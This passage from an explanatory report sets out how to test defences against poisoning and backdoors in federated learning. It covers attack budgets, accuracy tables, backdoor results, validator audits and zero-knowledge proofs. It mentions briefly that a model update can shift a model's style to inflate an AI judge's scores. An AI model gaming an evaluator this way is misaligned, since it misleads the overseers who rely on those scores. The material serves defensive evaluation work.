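A good result on MNIST may therefore reflect the dataset more than the defence. To check for this, testers should also run every attack with the defence switched off. Khan and colleagues also recommend attacks tailored to the defence. For the procedure above, the testers should know the threshold, all the budgets and the schedule of checks, and choose updates that stay just within them. Only the held-out examples and the random seeds should remain secret.

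Other tests are unrealistically hard. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that researchers have assumed attackers control up to 25% of participants. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested much smaller shares of attackers against a plain average of the updates, with no defence. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models.

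| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of participants send poisoned data | 0.01% send poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. But a ten-point loss from one participant in 10,000 is a serious failure for a validator with a one-point tolerance. Their stronger evidence is that simple defences, such as limiting the length of each update, kept the loss below 1% in most settings even when 1% of participants were hostile. Those results cover only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors.

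Chen and colleagues tested backdoors with 1% to 10% of participants hostile. The server chose ten of 100 participants at random each round, so attackers could not choose when to take part. Under these conditions, attacks that had looked uniformly strong became unreliable, and a larger hostile share did not always help them. On one set of shopping records, an attack succeeded only when ordinary accuracy also collapsed. On images and text, however, several attacks still worked well. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an attack's success, its stability and how much it lowers ordinary accuracy together, averaged over the last tenth of training.

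Their test used no defence, and many real systems also run without one. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms they list, 11 offer no protection against poisoning.

The right share of hostile sources to test depends on how sources join. One hostile source in 20 is realistic for a group of companies, but the same 5% would be far too high for a billion phones. A reasonable test of the procedure would use zero, one and three hostile sources, with image, text and tabular data, and 20 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 180 runs per attack. Even if an attack fails with all 20 seeds, its true success rate in that setting could still be as high as 14%.

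The runs without hostile sources measure false rejections. These runs should include some honest sources with unusual data. The testers should report false rejections separately for each source, because the average rate could be low even if the validator rejects nearly everything from one hospital.

### Checking the validator

All these protections assume an honest and competent validator. A validator might favour a business partner's updates, or its own labels might be wrong. Attackers also have reason to corrupt its data. In *XFED* (2026), FLTrust was the only one of nine defences that effectively limited a new attack, and it depends on the server's own trusted data. If those data were corrupt, FLTrust's trust scores could favour the attacker.

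An outside auditor can reduce this risk by relabelling 300 random examples from the working set. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, the auditor may not be able to tell a planted error from an accidental one. The auditor can also submit updates known to be harmful and check that the validator rejects them.

If an AI judge does the scoring, Lonkar recommends comparing its scores, for each new update, with those of a trusted procedure such as expert review. A single check at the start isn't enough, because an update may change the model's style in a way that happens to raise the judge's scores.

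Before the first submission, the validator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the held-out data and the acceptance rule. An auditor who is later shown the data and the rule can confirm that neither has changed.

A cryptographic proof can show that the validator followed its rule. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

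1. Each participant publishes a commitment to its update, a sealed value that it can't change later, and sends the update itself to the server.
2. The server averages all the updates and measures how closely each one's direction matches the average.
3. It excludes updates below a public threshold and combines the rest.
4. It publishes a proof that it did all this correctly, using every valid submission.

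The proof does not reveal who or how many participants were rejected, which gives an adaptive adversary less to learn from. But honest participants also can't tell when the server has rejected them, and a corrupt server could privately tell an accomplice. In tests on three datasets, attacks lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the group's earlier method, whose steps are too complex to prove efficiently. At the scale tested, the proofs took minutes to create and check, and hundreds of megabytes to store.

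*PRoVeFL* (2026) divides the work between servers that check one another. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption key and the round stops. This protects the model but lets a dishonest server halt training.

A valid proof shows only that the server applied the stated rule to the submitted updates, not that the rule or its threshold is any good. Under one of the attacks that Lesaignoux and colleagues tested, their filter classified only 81% of participants correctly when 40% were hostile, and the proof would still have been valid. A similar proof for held-out screening could show that the validator computed each score correctly from data it had committed to in advance, but not that the labels were right, that the data resembled real use, or that an accepted update had no backdoor.
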